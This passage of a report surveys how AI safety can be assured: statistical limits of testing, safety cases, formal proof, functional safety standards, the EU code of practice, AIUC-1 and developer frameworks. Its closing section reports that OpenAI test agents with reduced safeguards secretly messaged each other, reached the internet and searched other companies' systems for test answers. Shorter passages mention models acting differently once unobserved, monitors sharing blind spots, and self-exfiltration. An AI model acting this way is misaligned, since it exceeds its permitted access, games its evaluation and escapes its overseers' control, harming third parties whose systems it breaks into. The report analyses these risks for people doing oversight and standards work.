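| Large release of radioactive material | 1 in 1,000,000 | Guideline proposed for further study |

The one-in-a-million figure dates from the Commission's 1986 policy statement on safety goals. According to a staff paper from the NRC (1998), the figure applied to a large release of radioactive material, which normally happens only if the containment fails as well as the core. The staff later gave up trying to define such a release because the figure was stricter than the health goals it was meant to support. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, finds that meeting even the less strict objectives would satisfy the public health goals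 by a significant margin.

Tegmark's figure of one in 10,000 is right for a meltdown, but it is an objective, not a condition of each plant's licence. The Commission's guidance, quoted in a later NRC paper, was to use safety goals generically "and not to make specific licensing decisions". In votes published by the NRC (2000), commissioners were still debating whether to make the core-damage objective a full safety goal.

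Operators calculate whether a plant meets these figures, because accidents are too rare to measure the risk directly. With about 100 reactors, a risk of one in 10,000 a year each would mean one damaged core per century across the country. To calculate the risk, operators trace how an accident could develop and multiply the probabilities along the way. Suppose that a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, that all its backup generators fail on one such occasion in 1,000, and that staff cannot restore power in time on one occasion in ten. This sequence would damage the core about five times in a million years. The plant's total risk is the sum over every sequence the analysts have thought of.

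The calculation can therefore be precise but omit a serious hazard. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) objects that such assessments count only damage to the core, although used fuel in the storage pools is also dangerous. Nuclear analysts have decades of data on pumps and generators, and they know how the parts connect. An AI developer who tried the same calculation would have to multiply guessed probabilities.

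### How much a clean test record proves

The obvious alternative to a calculation with no data behind it is to run the system many times and count the failures. A short derivation shows how much such testing can establish.

Suppose that a system fails each trial with the same unknown probability *p*, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a clean run would be a surprising piece of luck. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains, the 95% upper bound, satisfies

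(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Without other evidence, *n* clean trials cannot support a claim of a lower failure rate than this, even if the true rate is far lower or zero. To support a claim of one failure in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. To support a claim of one in a million, the tester needs about three million.

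Whether such a rate is good enough depends on how often people use the system. The next table assumes an AI agent that carries out ten million tasks a day.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Clean trials needed | Failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 10 a day |
| 1 in 3.65 billion | 11 billion | 1 a year |

Ten failures a day might be acceptable if each one is a badly formatted file, but not if each deletes a company's records. Rare disasters are difficult to test for because the eleven billion trials in the last row equal three years of the agent's entire traffic. To show by testing alone that a service will fail no more than once in any given period, the tester needs three such periods without a failure.

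If one failure turns up, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the claim of one in 10,000 needs about 47,000 trials. The bound also rises if the person or program grading the trials misses failures. If half of the failures are missed, a record with no failures supports a bound of only 6/*n*.

Aviation faced this limit on testing decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A computer that just met this target would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With ten thousand computers tested at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

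The two NASA researchers also checked whether testers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one earlier experiment, a program's failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes. But the common bugs show up first and each remaining one takes longer to find, so finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

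Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with the observer's prior beliefs. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To give it an even chance of lasting a million hours after the same test, the observer would have to draw nearly all of that confidence from prior belief.

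A developer's good record does little to justify such a belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after *n* successes in *n* projects, an observer who began with no opinion should expect the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten models released without a disaster, the eleventh would have about a 92% chance of avoiding one, which is encouraging for an ordinary product but far too low where failure would be a catastrophe.

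AI developers have an advantage over the makers of flight computers because they can run thousands of identical copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could seldom afford more than ten copies of the equipment. A large company can afford three million short trials. At this scale, the weak point is the derivation's assumptions that the trials are independent and that *p* stays the same.

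### Why trials of an AI model count for less

Testers seldom have three million different tasks. They usually write fewer scenarios and vary the names, wording or files, and a model that handles one version correctly will often handle the others correctly for the same reason. Suppose a tester builds a million trials from 1,000 scenarios, and all versions of a scenario succeed or fail together. The tester then has 1,000 independent trials, and the bound is three in 1,000 instead of three in a million. Random samples of real tasks would avoid this, but a developer may be unable to use them for privacy reasons, and some tasks are too dangerous to repeat for a test.

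The trials must also resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody could predict it for one environment from tests in another. Customers use a general-purpose model in many different environments and keep finding new uses for it. Some users also look for inputs that make it fail. If one of them publishes a reliable way around a safeguard, the failure rate can jump suddenly even though the model has not changed. Models that recognise tests may also behave differently once the test is over.

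After a developer updates a model, earlier test results may no longer apply. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the possible damage from a bad repair has no upper limit. The only way they saw to regain confidence was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. In conventional software, an engineer can see which lines have changed and argue that the rest behaves as before. Retraining may change all of a neural network's internal values, so the engineer can't identify a part that stayed the same. Unless the developer has some other reason to think the old results still apply, the count of clean trials restarts at zero. A developer who needs three million trials and updates the model monthly would then have to run three million new trials each month.

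Testing is still useful, because a few hundred trials are enough to reveal a common failure and a single failure can refute a claim of safety. Tests are poor evidence only for the claim that something very rare will not happen.

Engineers avoid proving very low failure rates directly by dividing protection between layers, as the owner of the tank did. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden action in one task in 1,000, and a separate check misses one attempt in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a forbidden action succeeds once in a million tasks. Testers can support each figure with about 3,000 trials without a failure, whereas testing the combined rate directly would take about three million.

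The safety claim now depends on the versions failing independently, and Butler and Finelli explain why testing cannot establish this. To rule out joint failures at a rate of one in a million, the testers would have to run the combined system millions of times, which is what they hoped to avoid. In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

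The lesson applies to having one AI model monitor another. Two models trained on similar text are likely to miss the same problems, and an argument that leads the first into error may do the same to the second. A conventional program that refuses payments above a fixed sum is a better check, because its decision doesn't depend on how a request is worded. The engineer still has to argue from how the program works that it is independent, and set out that argument where others can challenge it.

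### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. British regulators used the idea widely after 1988, when explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. Offshore operators now have to explain why their own installation is safe, whereas earlier rules mostly specified which precautions to take. The method suits unusual systems because the developer chooses the evidence and the regulator need not have foreseen the design.

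A company that uses an AI agent to handle expense claims might want to show that the agent cannot pay out more than £500 without a person's approval.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Large payments need approval | One payment service handles every payment and refuses larger ones without approval | The service's code, and tests of sums just above and below the limit |
| The agent cannot go around the service | It holds no bank passwords and cannot reach the bank's network | A list of its permissions, and a report by testers who tried to break out |
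| The agent cannot approve its own payments | Approval requires a physical key that a manager carries | The key system's settings, and a log of approvals |

A reviewer would look for ways the main claim could be false even if the evidence were true. For example, the agent could make twenty payments of £499, and the company would lose almost £10,000 even though all three rows held. The company should therefore also set a daily limit, and the case would then need evidence about how the service adds up the payments. The reviewer might also ask whether a manager with 300 requests waiting reads any of them.

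The case includes almost no claims about what goes on inside the model. It would hold even if the agent were confused or hostile, and the company could replace the model without writing a new case, provided the permissions stayed the same. The case is also narrow, since it does not show that the agent treats employees fairly or keeps their medical receipts private. Each of those claims would need its own argument.

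*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that frontier AI is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The argument from inability is the simplest, since a model that cannot help an expert design a pathogen will not help a novice, but it stops holding as models improve. The argument from control is the closest to IEC 61508 and to the expenses example. The argument from good behaviour must rely largely on tests and on knowledge of the model's internals, so the problems with clean trials apply to it too. The argument from AI advisers requires a safety case for the advisers themselves.

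Safety cases can also fail badly. A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft type had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the case had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case as paperwork. An author who already believes the conclusion will tend to collect evidence for it, so someone else has to look for flaws in the argument and needs enough access to find them.

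### Proof, and the world outside it

Mathematical proof seems to offer a way around the limits of testing, because it covers every possible input at once. The fullest proposal for applying it to AI is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. Their approach has three parts:

1. a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world outside it;
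2. a **safety specification**, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
3. a **verifier**, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

The guarantee may be a probability, such as a chance of less than one in a million that a forbidden outcome occurs. An auditor would not have to trust the developer's tests, because anyone could check the proof.

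This works well for limiting the expenses agent's payments. The world model describes the payment service and its connections, the specification sets a daily limit, and the verifier proves that no sequence of requests can exceed it. The proof covers every message the agent could send, so nobody has to predict what the agent will do. Proving that the agent never assists a fraud would run into the same problem as proving robustness to malicious use, because the world model would have to include restaurants, employees and their motives.

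Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product as people use it in the real world. Bridge builders handle the same gap by making the bridge stronger than their calculations require. Software has no general equivalent of this safety margin. A developer can make a proof cover more of what might happen by choosing a pessimistic world model, for example one that assumes every network message may be hostile. But if the model is pessimistic about everything, the only provably safe action is to do nothing.

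Littlewood and Strigini also worried that proofs might contain mistakes, but correctly expected better techniques to reduce that problem greatly. A modern proof checker is a fairly small program that confirms every logical step, and by 2026 AI systems were writing long proofs that such checkers accept. This removes much of the human work that proofs used to require. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues reported in *seL4* (2009) that it took about 20 person-years to prove that an operating-system kernel of under 10,000 lines matched its specification. With AI to write the proofs, developers can reasonably aim to verify much more of the conventional software around a model, including permission checks, the barriers that isolate an agent, and the off switch. A coding agent could also supply proofs with the programs it writes.

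Making proofs easier to produce does not help anyone decide what to prove. If an AI system writes both the specification and the proof, the checker will confirm that they match even if the specification omits the twenty small payments. A person still has to check that the specification matches what people want, which is much less work than checking the proof.

Making proofs easier to produce also does not make a neural network easy to describe. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argued that formal verification of aircraft computers is tractable only if engineers design the system with it in mind. Nobody designs the internal structure of a large language model in the ordinary sense, let alone for verification. Researchers can prove some narrow properties of networks, such as that small changes to an image will not alter its label, but they have had trouble extending even these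 results to large networks. The promising use of proof is therefore to verify the restraints around a model, not the model itself.

### What functional safety standards say about AI

In 2024 ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions that offers guidance but sets no requirements. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). At that time the established functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some explicitly forbade it.

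TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. For Class II those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. For Class III no adequate methods are known. TR 5469 then considers what the AI is used for.

| Role of the AI | Class I | Class II | Class III |
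|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A and B: part of a safety system, or a tool for developing one | Existing standards | Existing standards and additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| Level C: outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | Existing standards | Existing standards and additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| Level D: separated so that it cannot affect the safety function | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

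The bottom row matters most for frontier models. According to the report, deep learning models are likely to be in Class II or III. A general-purpose model probably belongs in Class III, because nobody can list all the properties it would need. Engineers could still use one at Level D if a barrier keeps it from interfering with the protection. The agent in the expenses example is roughly in this position. A system can fall into Level C more easily than it might seem. The report's example is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and an agent that runs a chemical process efficiently but close to its limits would have this effect.

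The report also explains why ordinary verification is poorly suited to machine learning. Training data takes the place of a written specification, so there are no separate statements to check. In conventional software, engineers can test the fix for each hazard separately, but training examples added to fix one problem may weaken the fix for another. Statistical claims about performance assume that the test data are similar enough to what the system encounters in use, and the two can become less similar as conditions change.

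The report's main remedies are architectural. A conventional backup can take over when a monitor detects an unfamiliar input or an unsafe output. Alternatively, a supervisor can keep the AI's actions within limits that engineers have shown to be safe. The report warns that if these limits are too simple and tight, the AI merely imitates the supervisor and there is no point in using the AI. If the machine takes time to stop, the supervisor must also step in early enough to bring it back to safety.

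These methods assume that engineers can define a safe state. A robot arm can stop moving, and a chemical plant can close its valves. The safe state is less clear for an AI agent halfway through moving a company's database, because stopping may leave the data fragmented. The report's definition of harm also covers only injury, ill health and damage to property or the environment, so it excludes a leak of private messages.

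A successor with actual requirements, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is being developed. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for the first part, lists requirements for AI inside safety functions, conventional functions that keep an AI system safe, and AI as a design tool. Specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together, according to BSI. The third part, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when voting closed in April 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

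The new edition of IEC 61508 will refer to this work. The IEC catalogue entry lists a clarification about AI and new requirements for the independence of safety assessors among the changes. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* applies the first part of the standard to Class I software, and to Class II in combination with TS 22440. For Class III, it says only that engineers can apply integrity levels to the hardware that runs the software.

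## What existing AI standards and codes require

Functional safety standards barely cover general-purpose models, but the companies that build these models can follow other standards, frameworks and codes. For the same model, a developer may hold a certificate for its management system, use a US government framework and have signed a European code. Most of these documents are voluntary, and only some deal with the model itself.

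### A certificate for the company

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for which an AI company can be certified. It covers the company's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines it uses to run its AI work. The company must decide which activities the system covers, write an AI policy, and assess both the risks of its AI and its effects on people and society. It must also audit itself and have its senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from and keeping event logs, and the company must justify any it leaves out.

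None of this limits what a model may do. Suppose a company's policy is to test whether each release can help with cyberattacks and to have a named manager accept the result. The certifier's auditor would check that the test took place, that the manager signed, and that the company periodically reviews the policy. If the test showed that the model could help with cyberattacks and the manager accepted the risk under the company's own criteria, the company could in principle keep its certificate.

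A certificate is also weaker evidence about models released after the audit. Certifiers normally audit a management system in full every three years, with shorter surveillance visits in between, while a frontier developer may release several models a year. Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, so every model it has released since came after the audit behind that certificate.

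ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to the bodies that certify organizations against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to the general rules for certifiers of management systems by specifying what auditors must know about AI and how much time they must spend on an audit. Accreditation bodies can use it to judge whether a certifier is competent. This should make certificates from different certifiers more comparable, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no requirements that a model itself must meet.

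### The American framework

The usual reference in the United States is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023 for voluntary use. It divides risk management into four functions: "govern" (setting policies and assigning responsibility), "map" (working out where a system will operate and whom it could harm), "measure" (testing for the risks and tracking them), and "manage" (deciding which risks to act on and acting on them).

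The functions break down into 72 desired outcomes. One is that an organisation regularly evaluates a system for safety risks and shows that the remaining risk is within a tolerance the organisation sets for itself. NIST does not issue certificates, and a company that ignores half of the outcomes can still say it uses the framework.

NIST is revising its AI Risk Management Framework, partly for political reasons. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (SI stands for "super intelligence"). The accompanying illustration shows the same four functions.

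Two weeks earlier the agency had asked for comments on another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. Researchers can measure it by giving one group of volunteers a model and another only ordinary tools, then comparing how well the groups do. A cap on uplift would be a natural performance requirement for limiting a model's help with biological weapons, but a committee can hardly set one while experts are still working out how to measure uplift.

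### European standards for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses standards much as British law on electrical goods does. It sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and leaves the detail to CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard. If it finds that the text reflects the law accurately, it submits the reference for publication in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

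So far this route has produced a standard for company procedures. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents EN 18286 as the first harmonised standard for the Act. The standard specifies the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers, including governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules.

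CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from May, would come closer to the kettle procedure. The provider would follow similar steps, from identifying the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse to reducing risks in a set order of preference. The provider must also test the system against a written plan and keep collecting information after the sale. The draft partly accounts for how AI differs from appliances by including interaction with other AI systems in foreseeable misuse.

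Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the European draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two companies selling similar hiring tools could therefore adopt different criteria and both comply. IEC 61508 also leaves the tolerable level to others, but it converts that level into a failure rate that engineers must meet.

The wider programme is late. A list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, shows 18 published documents from the responsible committee and 35 still in development. In October 2025 the standards bodies introduced a fast track, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If national members respond favourably to a draft, the bodies can publish it without the usual formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. They could therefore publish a standard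 that omits a hazard even if a reviewer has noticed the omission. CEN-CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary.

Legislators also postponed the rules themselves. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the delay in preparing standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Providers of systems for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, originally had to comply by 2 August 2026 and now have until 2 December 2027. Providers of high-risk AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

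Under the same regulation's recitals, an AI system fulfils a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. Systems intended solely for automation or better performance do not qualify. TR 5469, the technical report on AI in functional safety, would treat an agent that runs a chemical process close to its limits as able to affect safety indirectly. Under the regulation, that agent has no safety function if its maker sells it only to improve efficiency.

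A general coding agent would usually fall outside the high-risk rules because programming is not one of the listed uses. If a company built the same model into a tool for ranking job applicants, the rules would apply to that tool.

### The European code for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, one hundredth of the Future of Life Institute's proposed cap. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how they can do so. Signing the code is voluntary and is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta declined and must show compliance another way.

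The safety and security chapter contains ten commitments.

| Commitment | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety framework | Define risk tiers and the safeguards for each, forecast when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far, and reassess the framework at least once a year |
| 2. Identifying risks | Consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and look for other risks |
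| 3. Analysing risks | Test the model, work out how harm could come about, estimate its probability and severity, and monitor the model after release |
| 4. Accepting risks | Justify the criteria, allow a safety margin, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable |
| 5. Safety | Use safeguards that withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them |
| 6. Security | Protect the model against theft and unauthorised access |
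| 7. Model report | Explain to the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable, and keep the explanation up to date |
| 8. Responsibility | Decide who oversees, manages and checks the risks, and give them enough resources |
| 9. Serious incidents | Investigate them and send an initial report within 2 to 15 days |
| 10. Documentation | Keep technical records for at least ten years, and publish summaries where this is needed to assess or reduce risk |

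The security commitment is the most specific. A developer must protect its model against insiders and against an outside group equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Insiders include AI models that might copy themselves out of the company. The developer must keep a register of every device that stores the model, encrypt stored copies to a set strength, and review access at least every six months. It may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. An auditor could check most of this. A national intelligence service would have far more money than the group described, and the code leaves developers to judge whether to expect an attack from one.

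The code also sets clear deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer has two days to report its model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. These periods begin only when the developer becomes aware of the model's involvement, so the code requires it to look for incidents, including in police and media reports.

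The safety commitments leave much more to the developer. The developer decides where to set the risk tiers, although they must be measurable, refer to what the model can do, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. It also chooses the safety margin, which must allow for tests that understate the model's abilities, improvements after the tests, and users who get around the safeguards. The code gives no method for calculating the size of this margin, which can determine whether a model counts as having reached a tier. Suppose a developer sets a tier at the point where novices complete 50% of the steps in a dangerous laboratory task, and volunteers using its new model complete 42%. With a margin of five percentage points the model stays below the tier, but with a margin of ten it does not.

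The code also lists eight kinds of safeguards as examples, from filtering training data to restricting access to vetted users, but none is compulsory. A developer may express its risk estimate as a probability or as a word such as "moderate".

The code requires developers to use tests that are at least "state of the art", which its glossary defines as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. In the European draft standard on risk management, the phrase means generally accepted good practice and need not include methods that are still experimental. A company subject to both might therefore have to run a new test under the code that the draft standard would not require.

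The model report resembles a safety case. It must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail. For each relevant test, the developer must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that the AI Office can judge the results for itself. The developer must repeat the assessment before releasing any change to the model that undermines the explanation. IEC 61508 similarly requires work to return to an earlier phase after a modification. A developer acting in good faith can submit an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late, so the model may have been on sale for three weeks before the AI Office receives the full report.

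### Outside evaluators under the code

Before release, both the developer's own staff and independent external evaluators must test the model. Samwald and colleagues define independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. An evaluator that earned most of its income from one AI company would seem to fail this test, but the code gives no percentage. The developer must give evaluators adequate access, information, computing power and time. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internal activity and to a version with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, 20 business days is long enough for most risks and methods.

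A developer can skip external evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not add materially to the risk, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. The reference can be any model that was on the market before the code appeared, if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A series of comparisons can therefore begin with a model that nobody assessed under the code.

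The other exception applies if the developer searches early and still cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. A public call open for 20 business days is an example of a sufficient search. The developer may then go ahead, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty in its decision. This is a practical response to a shortage of experts, but it makes the requirement weakest for the risks that the fewest outsiders know how to test.

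After release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to any reasoning these versions write down. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, nor may it delay their publications by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. These limits protect researchers whose findings would embarrass the company.

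All these people examine the model, but the developer itself assesses whether it has followed its own framework. The code requires external assurance on that point only "as appropriate", so it requires outside evaluation but not a full audit. The AI Office provides some of the missing scrutiny, because it receives the framework and the model reports and can request more records. How well it does so will depend on whether its staff have the time and skill to challenge what they read.

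Internal deployment gets less scrutiny than release. The commitment to proceed only if risks are acceptable also covers a developer's own use of a model, but the full assessment and report are generally required only before the model goes on the market. Until then, the developer must run lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a set amount of training compute. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months before any outside evaluator had to see it.

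Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

A test of the model alone cannot establish what an agent can do in a particular company, because that also depends on the agent's tools, passwords and spending limits. AIUC-1 is a private standard that addresses this problem. Its owner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), works on insurance for AI agents and so has a commercial interest in certifying them.

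AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the international Financial Stability Board, illustrates the standard with an agent that might make an unauthorised refund. The company deploying the agent restricts it to approved tools, limits the rate or value of its transactions, and records every tool use. It can also require human approval for sensitive actions. An independent assessor then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its intended scope. The assessor's report covers the findings, the fixes, the results of retesting and the remaining risk.

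AIUC-1 is the most like the kettle standard of all these texts, because it pairs a safeguard with an attempt to defeat it. But in this example it sets no required number of attempts, whereas the kettle standard requires 100 cycles for the second cut-out. The report records whatever acceptance criteria apply. The number of attempts matters because even if an assessor made 300 independent attempts and none succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would still be 1%, and that bound would cover only the kinds of attack the assessor tried. AIUC leaves the final decision on whether the risk is acceptable to the institution that deploys the agent.

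The submission also lists changes that should prompt reassessment, including a new model version, a new tool, a higher transaction limit and wider permissions. Programmers often change such settings on coding agents, so a certificate for one configuration could soon be out of date. AIUC prefers targeted retesting where a company can show that a change doesn't affect the rest of the system, which is easier to show for a new transaction limit than for a retrained model.

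AIUC recommends using records of an agent's inputs, tool use, permissions and human approvals as evidence of what it did. It would treat the model's written reasoning as an unverified explanation, because the reasoning may not match the steps the model took. This is sound advice for an auditor, although written reasoning can still point to a problem that the other records would not reveal.

### The developers' own frameworks

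The leading developers published safety frameworks before the EU code required them. A framework lists dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and specifies which safeguards the company will apply once a model reaches that threshold. The EU code now sets requirements for signatories' frameworks, and California requires its largest developers to publish a framework and follow it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's framework, revised in September 2025, added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers. It also extended safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed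 up AI research. This requirement goes further than the EU code, which does not always require a full assessment before internal use.

Companies can also loosen these policies. OpenAI's revised policy allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped an earlier promise to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. It replaced the promise with a public safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases. Such changes can be justified, since a threshold written in 2023 may turn out to be badly chosen. But customers and regulators who relied on the earlier promise had no say in its removal. The EU code allows changes, but a signatory must record how and why it made them and give the AI Office the new text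 within five business days.

### The requirements side by side

A dash in the table marks a cell where the text imposes nothing.

| Text | Scope | Risk threshold | Required safeguards | Required test | Independent check | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management of AI | Company's own | Chosen from a list, with omissions justified | — | Certifier, if the company wants a certificate | Certificate refused or withdrawn |
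| NIST framework 1.0 | Any organisation that adopts it | — | — | — | — | — |
| EN 18286 and the draft on risk management | Providers of high-risk AI | Provider's own | Chosen by the provider | Provider's own test plan (draft) | — | Loss of the presumption of conformity; fines under the Act once its rules apply |
| EU code | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Developer's own tiers and margin | Specific for security, open for safety | Evaluations for each systemic risk, with no pass mark | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions | No release until the risk is acceptable; fines under the Act |
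| AIUC-1 | An agent as deployed | Deploying company's own | Limits on tools and transactions, and records of use | Attempts to cause unauthorised actions | Independent assessor | No certificate |
| Developers' frameworks | The developer's own frontier models | Developer's own | Developer's own | Developer's own | Differs by company | Developer may delay release; legal penalties only where a law applies |

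The NIST row is empty except for its scope, as one would expect of voluntary guidance. The tests cell for ISO/IEC 42001 is empty because its auditors check how a company manages testing, not how a model performs. The European standards include no independent check, and under the Act the providers of most listed uses, including hiring tools, assess their own compliance.

Every entry in the threshold column, except the dash for NIST, means that the company building or deploying the AI decides what level of risk a model must stay below, and nobody else has set such a level.

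### Whether this amounts to certifying paperwork

A company could satisfy most of these requirements by producing documents. It writes a policy, follows it and keeps records, and the auditor confirms that the records exist. The people who prepared the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft also had a process, and they treated it as paperwork. Letting companies choose their own thresholds also gives them an incentive to set loose ones. Strict limits are easier to break, so a compliance audit may find more faults with the more careful company.

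The case for process standards is that nobody yet knows enough to write better ones. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge in the code's recitals that finding the most effective methods for making these models safe "remains an evolving challenge". They want the code to recognise alternative methods that achieve equal or better results, and a fixed test could discourage developers from looking for them. Dean Ball's warning about rules that build in early assumptions also supports this approach, and IEC 61508's requirements for how programmers work provide a precedent. Process standards at least require a developer to look for dangers and record what it finds, so it cannot easily claim ignorance after an accident.

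The immaturity of AI science is a convincing reason for the more general standards to omit concrete requirements on the chance of a catastrophe, and on uplift while its measurement remains unsettled. It is a much less convincing reason to omit them for the software and controls around a model. The EU code already sets concrete security measures, and AIUC-1 includes tests of forbidden actions. An engineer can test today whether an agent can exceed a payment limit, open a file it has no permission to read, or keep running after an operator stops it.

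Process rules should also help the science mature by producing evidence that standards committees could later use to set thresholds, but the committees have to be able to see that evidence. Certifiers normally keep their audit reports confidential. Under the EU code, the AI Office sees the detailed results, but developers need to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk. They may remove commercially sensitive information. A committee that wanted to set a limit on uplift would have to rely largely on what companies had chosen to disclose.

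## What the incidents of 2026 show about the gap in the rules

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI agents had acted outside their limits, in several cases by breaking into other organisations' computers. Most of these agents were in training, being tested or doing research for the company's own staff, but most AI standards and codes take full effect only when a company sells or releases something.

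### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July, OpenAI reduced the safeguards on several of its models to test how well they could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Some then searched other companies' systems for the answers to their test. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

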